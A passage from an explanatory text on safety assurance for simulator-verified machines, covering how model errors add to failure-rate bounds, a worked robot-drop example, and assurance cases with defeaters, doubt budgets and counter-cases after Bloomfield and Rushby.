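- The system-model error, which is the change in the failure rate because the real machine behaves differently from the simulated one.
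- The environment-model error, which is the change in the failure rate because real roads, weather or people differ from the simulated ones.

Unlike in bounds such as the simulation lemma, a model error counts here only as far as it changes the failure rate. If clouds don't affect safety, a simulator can draw them all wrongly without adding to the total.

Suppose a robot must drop fewer than one in 10,000 items (0.01%). If it handles 100,000 simulated items without dropping any, its failure rate in the simulator is at most 0.003%, with 95% confidence. The two model errors together can then be at most 0.007%. Showing this by testing the real robot would take about 43,000 items without a failure, but 30,000 such items would be enough to show directly that the robot meets the threshold.

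The division therefore saves work only if the designer can limit the model errors with less work than counting real failures would take. He and colleagues suggest measuring where the simulated and real machines behave differently, and estimating how much more or less often each scenario occurs in reality than in the simulator. They acknowledge that both are difficult, because data about the real system are limited and real scenarios have many variables. They also suggest assuming that people who react to the machine will behave in the worst way that is reasonable given laws and knowledge of the application, much as the RSS rules do.

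The formal proof for the first group of scenarios also relies on a model, and none of the four quantities accounts for the chance that this model is wrong. The designer has to add that chance to the total separately.

### Model validity as a claim with its own evidence

Safety engineers collect such doubts in an assurance case, which developed from the narrower safety case. *Formalism in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is safe to deploy, with claims about the system and its context and evidence for them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering: the model of the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out the steps they call the most important and failure-prone, which are the overall assurance case, the search for hazards and the check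 that the requirements deal with those hazards.

In an assurance case for the leaning object, the main claim is that the object stays inside its interval. The proof is evidence for one supporting claim, that the controller is safe if b lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pushes take effect immediately. The other two supporting claims, that b lies in that range for this motor and that pushes take effect immediately, need measurements.

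Suppose the designer has made 200 test pushes, and all gave estimates of b between 0.45 and 0.55. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish such a measured claim from the useful one, which here is that b will stay between 0.4 and 0.6 for as long as the machine runs. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the designer needs a further argument, such as one based on data about how fast this kind of motor wears out.

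Their method, Assurance 2.0, also requires the designer to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. It would if all 200 pushes were weak, since weak pushes can't reveal a motor that fails at strong ones. The designer records this doubt as a "defeater", a claim that challenges part of the argument. The designer must then refute it, for example by testing strong pushes with the object secured, or accept it as a remaining risk.

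The case also divides the 5% into parts. If the designer assigns a 2% doubt to the range of b, 2% to delays and 1% to wear, the chance that at least one of these assumptions is false is at most 5%, even if the doubts are related. Measuring the delay for a few hours might remove almost 2 percentage points, far more than any improvement to the proof could.

An assurance case can include only the doubts people have thought of, so it can leave out an unknown mechanism just as the model does. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend also writing counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe, and looking for evidence against the main claim. This makes an omission less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much.

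The evidence can also go out of date if the dynamics change. A University of York article on world models (2026) argues that a deployed system should both detect such a change and work out what it means for safety. In the leaning object example, the designer has to repeat the 200 measurements if someone replaces the motor.
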